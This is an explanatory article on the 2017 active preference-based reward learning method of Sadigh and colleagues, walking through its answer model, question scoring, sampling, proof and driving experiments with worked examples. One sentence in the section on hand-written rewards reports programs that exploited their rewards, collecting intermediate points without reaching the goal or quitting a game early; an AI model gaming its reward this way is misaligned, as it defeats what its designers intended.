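# Learning a robot's reward function from chosen comparisons: the 2017 method of Sadigh and colleagues and its assumption that people answer consistently

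## Teaching a robot by asking which of two movements is better

In preference-based reward learning, a robot estimates what a person cares about, and how much, by repeatedly showing them two short movements and asking which is better. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) described a version in which the robot builds each pair of movements itself so that the answer will reveal as much as possible. They tested it on a simulated car.

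### Trajectories, features and weights

A car behind a slower one on a two-lane road could overtake or stay behind. Each would be a different trajectory. A trajectory is one complete short movement of the car, including its position and speed at each moment and the steering and acceleration that produced them.

A raw trajectory is just a long list of numbers, and nobody has opinions about those. So the designer picks some features, meaning measured properties of a trajectory that a person might plausibly care about. With three features and some made-up totals, the two options might look like this:

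| Feature | Overtake | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Drift from the lane centre | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Closeness to the other car | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Each column lists the feature totals for one trajectory ξ, written Φ(ξ). A reward function turns this list into a single number, which is higher when the person likes the trajectory better. The 2017 method multiplies each total by a weight and adds the results, so R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ). The weights w represent how much each feature matters to this person.

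Suppose a driver in a hurry has weights of 0.9 for speed, −0.3 for drift and −0.3 for closeness. Overtaking then scores 0.51 and staying behind scores 0.36. A cautious driver with weights of 0.4, −0.5 and −0.7 gets −0.26 and 0.01, and would rather stay behind. (Doubling all of a driver's weights would never change which option wins, so only their relative sizes matter for the choice.)

The robot can compute the features of any trajectory but doesn't have the weights, so learning the reward function here means learning only the weights. The robot can then plan movements in situations that no question covered, which is the main reason to learn a reward instead of copying behaviour.

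The drawback of the weighted sum is that the designer has to think of the right features beforehand. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot playing a kind of mini-golf with eight targets of differing value. A weighted sum might need a separate feature for the distance to each target, whereas a more flexible reward function could use only the speed and angle of the shot. They consider the weighted sum highly restrictive, but grant that active methods typically need it to scale.

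### Why not a hand-written reward, a demonstration or a score?

An engineer could try to write down the weights directly, but this has repeatedly gone wrong. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe several failures in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, including programs that piled up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

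The standard alternative is for the person to demonstrate the task. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward function under which the demonstration would be close to the best possible. The person must be able to do the task well, and must do it the way they would want the robot to.

Robot arms make the first requirement hard to meet. Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012), in *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, asked 34 students with no robotics experience to guide a humanoid robot's seven-joint arm by hand through a task such as stacking a block or closing a box. The tasks were deliberately fairly easy, and the students could practise first. When the robot performed what it had learned from recordings of the whole movement, 16 of the 34 attempts succeeded, 9 partly succeeded and 9 failed. The learning algorithm, rather than the students' demonstrations,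 may have caused some of the failures, since the scores are for the robot's own performance. But the researchers also noted that such an arm was hard to move smoothly.

Steering the arm from a distance causes other problems. In *Novel Interaction Strategies for Learning from Teleoperation*, Akgun, Subramanian and Thomaz watched nine novices steer an arm with a hand-held control device. The novices frequently repositioned the arm to get the task right, and the robot tended to reproduce these extra movements as if they were part of the task.

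Driving is different because most adults can drive well, but the second requirement fails. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile simulated route, then brought them back on a later day as passengers. Each student rode with four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's, and their own. The students did not know that their own driving was included, and the researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed out distinctive wobbles to keep them from recognising it.

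Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. They mostly preferred the style they believed was theirs. Their preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought they had, which in turn had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. A program that learned these drivers' habits perfectly would therefore have driven more aggressively than they wanted. Asking them to "drive the way you'd like the car to drive" might not have helped much, because they knew their own driving so poorly.

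The study was small, with mostly young students choosing among four styles in a simulator that didn't move. Taken separately, only two of the four test tasks showed a significant difference. The size of the effect is therefore unreliable, but its direction is believable because earlier research had already found that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. Basu and colleagues also found that the gap between people's own style and their preferred style changed between tasks, and concluded that preferences depend on the driving situation. One fixed set of weights can describe a person's preferences only if the features account for that dependence.

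The person could instead watch one movement at a time and rate it from 1 to 10. Sadigh and colleagues thought this was difficult for people too, and Kaufmann and colleagues explain why it might be. A single movement gives the person nothing to compare it with, so they have to keep their own scale steady for the whole session. A 7 from the first minute may not mean the same as a 7 from the tenth. In a comparison, the person judges each movement against the other. Kaufmann and colleagues list less bias and less inconsistency among the advantages of comparisons over ratings, though this does not establish how consistent comparisons are.

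### One bit at a time

A comparison provides less detail than a demonstration. A demonstration is an entire trajectory, with a choice of steering and speed at every moment, while the answer to a comparison is only "this one" or "that one". Bıyık and colleagues point out that such an answer gives at most one bit of information, the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. In Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want*, Sadigh said that demonstrations are informative but can be noisy, whereas preferences provide at most one bit but are "way more accurate".

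Suppose there are five features, and the robot wants to place each feature's weight in one of ten ranges. That makes 100,000 possible combinations. Each answer can at best halve the number remaining, so the robot needs at least 17 answers, even if the person never makes a mistake. In practice it needs more, because real questions don't always split the combinations evenly. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from comparisons alone "very inefficient" because each answer conveys so little information, and propose using demonstrations as well. The number of comparisons needed grows quickly with the complexity of the reward function. According to Bıyık and colleagues, reward functions in the form of neural networks typically need tens of thousands.

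How much the robot learns depends on which questions it asks. If one trajectory keeps to the lane and the other veers off the road for no reason, practically every set of weights a person might have predicts the same answer, so the robot learns almost nothing from it. The robot learns much more from a choice between overtaking and staying behind, because hurried and cautious drivers would answer differently.

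Active learning means letting a learning program pick the examples that a person labels, with the aim of reaching a given accuracy from fewer labels. This takes more computation than passive learning, which uses whatever examples come along, and it could be slow in this case. Stanford News reported that Sadigh's earlier comparison method could take up to three minutes to generate its next question.

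To choose well, the robot also needs to track how uncertain it is about the weights. It does this with a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights. After each answer, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each set of weights by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the robot starts by treating its user as equally likely to be the hurried driver or the cautious one, and its model is that the hurried driver would pick overtaking 80% of the time and the cautious driver 30% of the time. If the user picks overtaking, the two products are 0.40 and 0.15, so the robot now gives the hurried driver a probability of about 73%.

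The 80% and the 30% come from an answer model, the robot's assumption about how likely a person with given weights is to give each answer. The 2017 method uses a logistic formula, in which the person is more likely to choose the better trajectory when the difference in reward is larger.

### Where the method came from

The answer model goes back at least to 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for ranking things that people had compared only in pairs. Each item has a hidden strength, and the stronger of two items is more likely to win, with a probability that depends on both strengths. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived a rule of the same form from an axiom about choice, and his version also covers choices among more than two options. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the Bradley-Terry model is still the most common way to turn comparisons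 into a reward function.

The weighted sum of features came from inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000 and Pieter Abbeel and Ng developed further in 2004. The 2017 method keeps that kind of reward function but learns it from comparisons instead of demonstrations.

In 2011, two groups independently introduced learning from comparisons into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Kaufmann and colleagues trace reinforcement learning from human feedback, now familiar from the training of large language models, to the same work. One of the two groups, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, soon added active learning in *APRIL* (2012). They had in mind swarms of small robots, where an expert can see whether the swarm as a whole is behaving well but can't say what reward each robot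 should get, let alone demonstrate the behaviour.

In APRIL the robot demonstrates a new behaviour, the expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and the robot uses the answer to decide what to demonstrate next. Each candidate behaviour divides the reward weights that fit all past answers into those that would rank it above the current best and those that would not. If the only goal were to learn the weights, an even split would be ideal. Akrour and colleagues cared more about finding a good behaviour quickly than about learning the exact reward function, so they favoured candidates for which they expected the winner of the next comparison to be good, whichever behaviour won.

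They tested this on two standard problems, getting an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. In both, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning needed fewer rounds, but it had started with an expert's trajectory.

The expert in these tests was a formula that always gave the right answer. Akrour and colleagues knew that real experts would make mistakes. They argued that with so few answers and so many weights to adjust, some set of weights would nearly always fit all the answers, and they left the handling of mistaken ones to future research. Such a fit lets the algorithm keep running, but weights that fit a mistaken answer are still wrong.

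By 2017, robots could already learn from comparisons and choose which ones to ask for. Sadigh and colleagues saw a shortcoming in how earlier methods got their questions. Some, including APRIL, searched a discrete or sampled set of candidates. Others, such as the 2011 method of Constantin Rothkopf and Christos Dimitrakakis, collected comparisons passively.

Neither approach looks promising for a car in traffic. Each question consists of a starting situation, the other car's movements, and two alternative sets of controls for the car being judged. Setting the steering and acceleration over five time steps for the other car and for each alternative takes around thirty numbers, plus more for where the cars start. Even if each of the thirty could take only two values, there would be about a billion possible questions, and a stored set can hold only a small fraction of them. Recorded traffic doesn't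 help much either, because some of the most informative situations, such as a choice between two bad outcomes, rarely occur on the road.

Sadigh and colleagues therefore proposed two hypotheses in their 2017 paper. The first was that a fixed set of candidate questions is ineffective when the questions are continuous and have this many dimensions, so the robot should construct each question from scratch. The second was that the robot would learn better reward functions, and learn them faster, by generating questions actively than by collecting answers passively.

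Both hypotheses are about the questions. The method represents the person only through the answer model, which the robot uses both to interpret each answer and to work out which question would be most revealing next. If the cautious driver picks the overtaking clip because the two clips looked much alike, or because she was thinking of a morning when she was late for work, the robot shifts its belief towards the hurried driver and designs its next question accordingly. With perhaps a few dozen answers in total, it has few chances to detect the mistake.

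## How the 2017 method learns from an answer and builds the next question

In the method of Sadigh and colleagues, each answer updates the belief about the weights, and the robot uses the new belief to build the next question. This loop stops after a preset number of questions and leaves a distribution over weights. A car needs a single set of weights to plan with, so Sadigh and colleagues used the average of the distribution.

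The update is short enough to do by hand. Building a question is much harder, because the robot has to evaluate each possible question against every set of weights it still considers, and both trajectories must be ones a car could drive.

### What a question consists of

Both trajectories in a query share a scenario, which consists of the starting situation and the other car's movements. Any difference between the trajectories' feature totals therefore comes from how the judged car drives.

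Four numbers describe the state of a simulated car: two for its position, one for its heading ψ and one for its speed v. The car has two controls, steering u₁ and acceleration u₂. Its position changes at the rate (v cos ψ, v sin ψ), its heading at the rate v · u₁, and its speed at the rate u₂ − μv, where μ is friction. Once the robot has chosen the starting state and the controls, these equations determine the rest of the trajectory.

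The robot chooses all 38 numbers in a query. Thirty are for steering and acceleration, and eight are for the starting states of the two cars.

The person's answer bears on only five numbers, one for each feature that Sadigh and colleagues gave the driving task: closeness to the edge of the road, position within the lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. The program adds up each feature's values over all time steps to get the five totals in Φ(ξ). Subtracting the totals of trajectory B from those of trajectory A gives φ, and the reward gap is w · φ. The method represents a question only by its φ, so two pairs of clips that look nothing alike on the screen are the same question if their feature totals differ by the same amounts.

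### From an answer to a belief

Write the answer as I, with I = +1 if the person picks A and I = −1 if she picks B. The answer model gives each trajectory a strength of exp(R), where R is its reward, and the probability of picking A is A's share of the combined strength. Dividing through by A's strength leaves a formula that depends only on the reward gap:

p(I | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I · (w · φ)))

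The person picks A 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4.

The starting belief is uniform over the unit ball, which contains every list of weights w whose length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most 1. This limit excludes no preference, since which trajectory the person prefers depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. Their overall size affects how reliably she picks it. Halving the weights halves every reward gap, so a choice with a predicted probability of 88% drops to 73%. The length of w therefore also measures how consistent the person is, and limiting the length limits that consistency, because w · φ cannot exceed the length of φ.

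In five dimensions, about two-thirds of a ball's volume lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so the starting belief gives more weight to people who are nearly as consistent as the cap allows. That level of consistency depends on the units the designer chose for the features. If every feature total were ten times as large, the same starting belief would describe people who almost always answer consistently.

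The method's belief covers a continuum of weights, but a few candidates are enough to show the arithmetic. Zhao's (2024) lecture slides, *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI*, use six candidates that each start with a probability of 1/6. The example here uses three candidates and two features, speed and distance kept from the other car.

- The brisk driver has weights (0.8, 0.6) and likes both speed and distance.
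- The tailgater has weights (0.6, −0.8) and likes speed and following closely.
- The dawdler has weights (−0.6, 0.8) and likes going slowly and staying well back.

Each of the three drivers starts with a probability of one-third. Suppose the first query has φ = (2, 1), so the car in A goes faster and keeps more distance than the car in B. The reward gap is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2 for the brisk driver, 0.4 for the tailgater and −0.4 for the dawdler. The formula turns these gaps into probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40 for the answer A.

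If the person picks A, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's one-third by the probability that the candidate would pick A, then rescales the results to sum to one. The belief becomes 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. The brisk driver's probability rises because that candidate was the most likely to pick A. The dawdler's falls but remains well above zero, because a dawdler would pick A two times in five.

The same thing happens in the full ball. The weights with w · φ = 0 form a flat surface through the centre, separating the weights that favour A from those that favour B. An answer of A multiplies the belief by nearly 1 far out on the A side, by one-half at the surface, and by smaller and smaller numbers deeper into the B side. Because it never multiplies by zero, a single wrong answer cannot rule out the person's true weights, and later answers can raise the belief in them again.

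The order of the answers does not affect the result, because the update multiplies and a product is the same in any order. An answer from the first minute therefore counts as much as one from the last, which is right only if the person's weights stay the same throughout.

Contradictory answers can still change the robot's belief. Suppose the robot asks the φ = (2, 1) question a second time and the person now picks B. The belief becomes 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, rather than returning to one third each. The brisk driver would pick A nine times in ten and so is unlikely to give one answer of each kind, while the other two are close to undecided and more likely to do so. Under this model, inconsistent answers are evidence that the person has little preference between the two trajectories. If she in fact cared a great deal and had misread one of the clips, the robot would draw the wrong conclusion.

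### Scoring a question by what the less helpful answer would remove

The robot compares possible questions by scoring how much each would teach it. *APReL* (2021), a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, calls a rule for computing this score an acquisition function and lists several. The 2017 method uses a rule called volume removal, which works with the belief before it is rescaled.

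The total belief starts at 1. After the answer A to the first query, the three products add up to only 0.63, so the answer has removed 0.37. Had the person picked B, the products would have added up to 0.37, and 0.63 would have gone. The robot can't tell beforehand which answer it will get, so it credits the question with the smaller of the two amounts. It then looks for the question with the largest credit:

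maximize over φ: min{ E[1 − p(+1 | w)], E[1 − p(−1 | w)] }

Here E is the average over the robot's current belief. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) use the same rule in a follow-up paper, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, and say the minimum protects against whichever answer the person gives.

A second possible query has φ = (1, −2), so the car in A is a little faster and follows much more closely. The table compares the two queries.

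| Candidate | Reward gap for (2, 1) | Chance of picking A | Reward gap for (1, −2) | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk driver | 2.2 | 0.90 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Tailgater | 0.4 | 0.60 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Dawdler | −0.4 | 0.40 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| Average | | 0.63 | | 0.47 |

For the second query, an answer of A would remove 0.53 and an answer of B would remove 0.47. Its score is 0.47, compared with 0.37 for the first, so the robot asks the second. This choice makes sense because two of the three candidates lean towards A in the first query, making A the expected answer, while the tailgater and the dawdler strongly favour opposite answers in the second.

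The table also shows that a question's score is the probability of its less likely answer. This is because the amount that answer A removes is 1 minus the average chance of A, which is the chance of B, and the same holds in reverse. The score is at most one-half, which it reaches when the robot rates both answers equally likely. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore relate the rule to uncertainty sampling, an older form of active learning in which the program asks for the label it is least sure of.

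Some later papers write the rule differently. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses the average amount removed instead of the smaller amount. When each question has two possible answers, both versions pick the same question. If the chance of answer A is p, the smaller amount is the lower of p and 1 − p, the average is 2p(1 − p), and both are greatest when p is as close as possible to one-half. Zhao's slides, however, cite the 2017 paper beneath a formula for the expected fall in entropy, which is information gain, a later rule that can pick different questions.

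Suppose the robot asks the second query and the person picks A. The robot's belief moves to 0.29 for the brisk driver, 0.64 for the tailgater and 0.07 for the dawdler. Under this new belief, the φ = (2, 1) query scores 0.33 and a repeat of the φ = (1, −2) query scores 0.30, which reverses their earlier ranking. The robot has already learned most of what it could from the second query, but asking it again would still add some information because the person could have picked A by mistake.

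The robot scores every question as if it were the last. Choosing the best series of questions in advance would be better in principle, but Bıyık and Sadigh note that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. (The 2017 paper includes a theorem on how far this question-by-question approach can fall behind.)

### Replacing the integral with a random walk

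The average in the score is a sum of three terms when there are three candidates, but it becomes an integral over five dimensions when every point in the unit ball is a candidate. The integrand is a product of logistic curves, one for each answer so far, and the integral has no convenient formula. Slow numerical integration is also impractical, because the robot must recompute the integral each time it considers a slightly different question.

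Sadigh and colleagues replaced the belief with a sample. The program draws M sets of weights from the current belief, so that likely weights turn up often and unlikely ones rarely. An average over the belief then becomes an ordinary average over the sample:

E[1 − p(I | w)] ≈ (1/M) · Σ (1 − p(I | wᵢ))

Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000 samples. If the samples were independent, the typical error in such an average would be at most about 0.016, which is small compared with the difference between 0.37 and 0.47. Samples from a random walk resemble their neighbours, so the real error is somewhat larger.

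The walk is an adaptive version of the Metropolis algorithm. The program holds one set of weights and proposes a random move to another set nearby. If the belief is higher there, the program moves. If the belief is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old one, and otherwise stays put. Over many steps, the share of time it spends in each region comes to match the belief. In the example, after the answer A to the second query, the program would accept a proposed move from the tailgater to the dawdler about one time in nine, because 0.10 is about a ninth of 0.90. The algorithm is adaptive because the program uses the sets of weights it has already visited to decide how far, and in which directions, to propose its next moves.

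This procedure uses only ratios, so the constant that would make the belief add up to 1 cancels, and the program never has to compute it. The program can store the belief as a list of past questions and answers, and multiply the factors together for any w it visits.

If the belief has several separate peaks, a random walk can stay near one and miss the others. The 2017 method avoids this problem because its belief is log-concave, meaning that the belief's logarithm never dips below the straight line between any two of its points and is shaped roughly like an upside-down bowl. The logarithm of the logistic formula has this shape as a function of w, and so does the logarithm of a uniform belief over a ball. Multiplying beliefs adds their logarithms, which preserves the shape. After any number of answers, the belief therefore has only one peak (or one flat top), and the walk can reach all of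 it. Sadigh and colleagues also cited algorithms that sample from log-concave distributions in polynomial time, so the amount of computation grows manageably with the number of features.

The argument depends on the reward being a weighted sum. If the weights entered the reward in a more complicated way, the logarithm could have several peaks. Even with a weighted sum, sampling gets harder as the number of weights grows. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on later methods of this family, says that keeping a full belief restricts them in practice to simple reward functions.

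Log-concavity also has a drawback, because the belief keeps this shape whatever the person answers. The same thesis observes that a usually timid driver can drive more aggressively when in a hurry. If such a driver answers half the questions in one mood and half in the other, the accurate conclusion would be two clusters of weights. The 2017 belief will instead have a single peak, typically somewhere between the two, at weights that may not describe the driver in either mood.

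### The substitute update

The walk works best if it starts near the peak, because otherwise the program wastes its first steps getting there. Finding the peak of a product of logistic curves is a convex optimization problem. That is a well-understood kind, but the program would have to solve one after every answer. To save this time, Sadigh and colleagues replaced the logistic formula in the update with a similar function:

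min(1, exp(I · (w · φ)))

If a set of weights agrees with the person's answer, this function equals 1 and the belief in those weights doesn't change. If the weights disagree with the answer, the function equals exp(−g), where g is the size of the reward gap between the two trajectories, so belief falls more for weights that favoured the other trajectory more strongly.

The advantage of the substitute is that the walk can always start at w = 0, with no search. Every reward gap is zero there, so every factor equals 1, its largest possible value, and the belief is at its maximum. The substitute is also log-concave, so the argument about a single peak still holds. Bıyık and Sadigh kept it in their 2018 version and gave sampling speed as the reason.

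After any number of answers, the logarithm of the belief in w is minus the sum of the reward gaps on all the answers that w predicts incorrectly. Weights that get no answers wrong share the highest value. Those that get a few nearly even choices wrong are slightly lower, and those that get clear choices wrong are much lower. The method thus makes weights that contradict the answers less likely without eliminating them.

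This function does not give probabilities, because its values for the two possible answers add up to 1 + exp(−g) instead of 1. The sum is 1.11 for a reward gap of 2.2, 1.67 for a gap of 0.4, and 2 for a gap of zero, where both answers get the value 1.

Dividing the substitute by that sum gives exactly the logistic formula. Using the substitute is therefore the same as doing the correct update and then multiplying by 1 + exp(−g). This factor is larger for weights with a small reward gap and does not depend on the answer, so asking a question shifts the belief towards weights under which the person would be indifferent between the two options.

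In the example, the correct belief after the answer A to the φ = (2, 1) query was 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. The substitute gives 0.37, 0.37 and 0.25. The brisk driver and the tailgater both favour A, so both keep their full value, and the substitute loses the evidence that the brisk driver was more likely than the tailgater to choose A. After the answer A to the φ = (1, −2) query, the belief in the tailgater rises to 0.56 instead of the correct 0.64.

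The tilt is the same on both sides of the surface w · φ = 0, so it doesn't by itself push the robot towards either answer. It does make the belief somewhat less sharp, and because it favours short weights, the length of the learned weights can't be used to judge how consistent the person is. The peak of the belief can't be used as the final estimate either, because w = 0 stays at the peak however many answers come in. The average is still usable, because the weights that fit the answers lie on one side of zero and pull it that way. The convergence theorem covers only the logistic update, and Bıyık and Sadigh list the error from the substitute among the things their own version of the theorem doesn't account for.

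### From a score to steering commands

The robot searches over the five numbers in φ, but φ must be the difference between two trajectories that obey the equations of motion and share a scenario. This constraint is needed because most values of φ don't correspond to anything a car can do. For example, a car that goes much faster in one trajectory than in the other over five time steps will usually also end up nearer to the car ahead, so the φ = (2, 1) question, with more speed and more distance, might be impossible in many scenarios.

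The program satisfies this constraint by adjusting the 38 numbers that define the query rather than choosing φ directly. It runs the equations of motion with those numbers and computes φ from the features of the two resulting trajectories, so every φ it reaches belongs to a pair of drivable trajectories.

To know which way to adjust the numbers, it needs derivatives. The first step is to work out how the score responds to φ. For the φ = (2, 1) query the derivative is (−0.024, −0.018). The score would thus rise if A's lead in speed shrank, and also if its lead in distance shrank. Either change would make the brisk driver less certain to pick A, and the answer harder to predict. (The tailgater and the dawdler have exactly opposite weights, so their contributions cancel here.)

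The second step is to calculate how φ changes with the controls. Suppose that slightly harder braking at A's third time step would change φ by (−0.2, +0.1), because A would go slower and stay further back. The score would then change by 0.024 × 0.2 − 0.018 × 0.1, or about +0.003. This is an improvement, so the program makes A brake a little harder at that point.

It does the same for all 38 numbers at once, using the chain rule. The score depends on φ, which depends on the features at each time step, which depend on the positions and speeds, which depend on the starting state and all the earlier controls. Turning the wheel at the first step changes the car's position at every later step, so the derivative must include all these effects.

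This is why the features are smooth. Sadigh and colleagues measured closeness to the other car with a bump that rises gradually as the cars approach and is stretched along the other car's direction of travel. The feature for the edge of the road is a smooth bump too. If a feature recorded a collision only as a yes or a no, its derivative would be zero almost everywhere, so the program could not use it to find how to make one trajectory slightly riskier than the other.

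The program then uses the derivatives to increase the score. Bıyık and Sadigh say a quasi-Newton method is suitable for this. Such a method uses the changes in the derivatives over its recent steps to estimate how the score curves, which lets it take longer and better-aimed steps than if it simply moved in the direction where the score rises fastest.

It climbs only to the nearest peak, however. The equations of motion contain sines and cosines, the features contain bumps, and the score as a function of the 38 numbers has many separate hills. One starting point may lead to a question about overtaking and another to a question about drifting out of the lane, with no guarantee that either is the best available. Oddly, the method relies on this: Bıyık and colleagues reported in 2019 that it works well because the search gets stuck on local peaks, since the highest score of all goes to a pair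 of identical trajectories. (That is a property of the logistic score. If the program scored questions with the substitute function, an identical pair would remove nothing and score zero.)

### The wait between questions

After every answer, the program must run a new random walk and then a new climb before it can show the next question. It cannot prepare questions far in advance, because the best next question depends on the answer the person is about to give. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* describes the same problem in all the active methods it covers. Each query needs its own optimization, which may take a lot of computation, and the work cannot be done in parallel.

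Bıyık and Sadigh thought the delay could make the approach impractical for real-time use, so in 2018 they had the robot prepare ten questions at a time. It then needed only one round of computation for every ten answers. However, it chose the last nine questions in each batch without using the answers to the earlier questions in that batch, so it needed more questions in total.

They also stopped building questions by continuous optimization. Small changes to the 38 numbers barely alter the score, and a program that maximizes it ten times from the same belief can easily produce ten nearly identical questions. Instead, they sampled 500,000 pairs of trajectories once, computed φ for each, and reused that pool for every question in every experiment. To choose a batch, they scored the pool, kept the best 200 and thinned those to ten that differed from one another. In one of their thinning procedures,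 the program repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the one with the lower score. Where another car was present, they also kept its movements fixed to make the trajectories more realistic.

Using a pool is less of a departure from the 2017 hypothesis about fixed sets of questions than it appears, because the score depends only on φ. In the driving task φ has five entries, and half a million points can cover a five-dimensional region fairly densely. A pool can still miss the corners of that region. Random steering and acceleration seldom produce a clean overtaking manoeuvre, so a question that needs one may not be among the 500,000. A program that adjusts the controls step by step can work towards such a manoeuvre.

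## What the 2017 proof and driving experiments showed

Sadigh and colleagues supported their method with a proof, a simulation and a study with people. As a shortcut, the method scores each question as if it were the last. A strategy that planned several questions ahead might remove more of the belief with the same number of questions, and the proof puts an upper limit on how much more.

### What the theorem guarantees

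Imagine the best possible strategy for asking k questions, one that plans ahead and adapts to every answer. Sadigh and colleagues proved that their method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as this strategy once it has asked ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Volume here means the total belief before rescaling, which starts at 1 and falls with every answer. If ε is 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so thirty questions are enough to remove 95% as much as the best strategy removes with ten. Getting to 99% takes about 46. (These amounts are averages over the answers the person might give.)

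The proof uses adaptive submodularity, a property Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause defined for problems where a program makes one choice at a time and gets a result after each. It is a form of diminishing returns in which the expected gain from a given choice never rises as more results come in.

Volume removal has this property. Let a be the amount of the remaining belief that would survive the answer A, and b the amount that would survive the answer B. The answer A has probability a/(a + b) and removes b, while B has probability b/(a + b) and removes a, so the expected removal is 2ab/(a + b). Each further answer multiplies the belief by numbers between 0 and 1, so a and b can only shrink, and the expected removal shrinks with them. In the example with three drivers, the φ = (2, 1) question would remove a little under 0.5 on average if the robot asked it first, but only about 0.2 after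 the answer A to the φ = (1, −2) question.

Suppose the robot has asked some questions but has still removed less belief, on average, than the best k-question strategy would. Running that whole strategy now would close the gap, because removed belief never comes back. The strategy has only k questions, so at least one of them must close 1/k of the gap or more on average, and diminishing returns mean that asking it now would close at least as much. Under the 2017 score, the robot always picks the question with the largest expected removal, so its next question also closes at least 1/k of the gap on average. After l questions, at most e^(−l/k) of the original gap is left, and setting l = k · ln(1/ε) brings this fraction down to ε.

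The theorem assumes that the person answers exactly as the logistic formula predicts and that the program updates its belief with that formula, although in practice it uses the faster substitute. It also assumes that the random walk and the search for a question introduce no errors. This is hard to guarantee when the search stops at the nearest peak, and Sadigh and colleagues acknowledged that they could make no strict claim about convergence in general. Even a perfect search might make little progress if the available scenarios contain no revealing questions, since the theorem only compares the method with other strategies that choose from the same questions.

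A more basic limitation is that the theorem is about volume, not how close the robot gets to the true weights. The volume left after a series of answers is the probability that the robot originally gave to that series, so it falls whenever answers are hard to predict. Answers chosen by coin toss would reduce it too, because each answer removes at least the share of the remaining belief given by the question's score, however the person chose it. The identical pair is the extreme case, since every answer to it removes half of the remaining volume but the robot learns nothing.

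The guarantee is also quite loose. Ten questions with evenly balanced answers leave about a thousandth of the volume, so the best ten-question strategy removes at most 99.9%. Five balanced questions remove 97%. If such questions are available, the theorem therefore guarantees only that thirty questions will remove roughly as much volume as five could.

For questions prepared in batches of b, Bıyık and Sadigh proved a version of the result that needs b · ln(1/ε) times as many questions. They assumed pessimistically that only one question in each batch rules anything out. With batches of ten, the thirty questions become 300. A designer can't use numbers like these to predict how many questions a real person will have to answer, so the case for the method depends mostly on the experiments.

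### A simulated driver who never makes a mistake

The simulation used the five driving features and five time steps from the previous section. A program with hidden true weights stood in for the person, and Sadigh and colleagues tracked how closely the robot's belief matched those weights.

Their measure, usually called alignment, is the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights in the robot's belief. Suppose the true weights are the tailgater's, (0.6, −0.8). The cosine is 1 for the tailgater, 0 for the brisk driver, whose weights are at a right angle to these, and −1 for the dawdler, whose weights are opposite. When each driver has a probability of one-third, the alignment is 0. After the person answers A to the φ = (1, −2) question, the tailgater's probability is 0.64 and the dawdler's is 0.07, so the alignment rises to 0.57.

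Alignment doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector, so it doesn't show whether the robot has learned how reliably the person answers. It also counts all features equally, so an error in a weight that hardly affects the car's driving can lower the score as much as an error that makes the car hit something.

Sadigh and colleagues compared their method with two others:

- The non-active version took a random scenario, drew two sets of weights from the current belief, and worked out the best trajectory for each. The person then compared those two trajectories. This is a fairly strong opponent, since it still uses the earlier answers and shows sensible driving, but it makes no attempt to find the most revealing question.
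- The non-synthesis version scored questions by volume removal, but searched a sampled set of ready-made questions instead of building new ones.

The full method did significantly better than both the non-active version (paired t-test, t(1999) = 122.4, p < 0.0001) and the non-synthesis version (t(1999) = 35.4, p < 0.0001). After 200 questions, its belief distribution was concentrated near the true weights.

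Those t-values are very large, but their size depends on what the researchers counted as an observation. A paired test with 1,999 degrees of freedom has 2,000 pairs, which is the number that ten runs of 200 questions would give if alignment were measured after every question. Bıyık and Sadigh pooled their data in this way a year later, when they combined ten simulations and nine question counts in one significance test. If the 2017 pairs were of this kind, they were far from independent, because the alignment after question 101 is almost the same as after question 100. The effective sample size would then be closer to ten than to 2,000.

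Dividing each t-value by the square root of 2,000 gives a rough average difference of 2.7 standard deviations for the non-active version and 0.8 for the non-synthesis version. With ten independent pairs, these differences would give t-values of about 8.7 and 2.5. The advantage over the non-active version would still be clear. The advantage over the non-synthesis version, which used ready-made questions, would have a p-value of about 0.03 and would miss the usual 0.05 threshold after a correction for making two comparisons. This is the most pessimistic reading, but it suggests that the evidence for choosing questions actively was much stronger than the evidence for building them from scratch.

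Biyik, Anari and Sadigh later used a sounder design to compare batch methods in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024). They simulated 100 different reward functions for each task and summarized each run by the area under its alignment curve before testing for differences.

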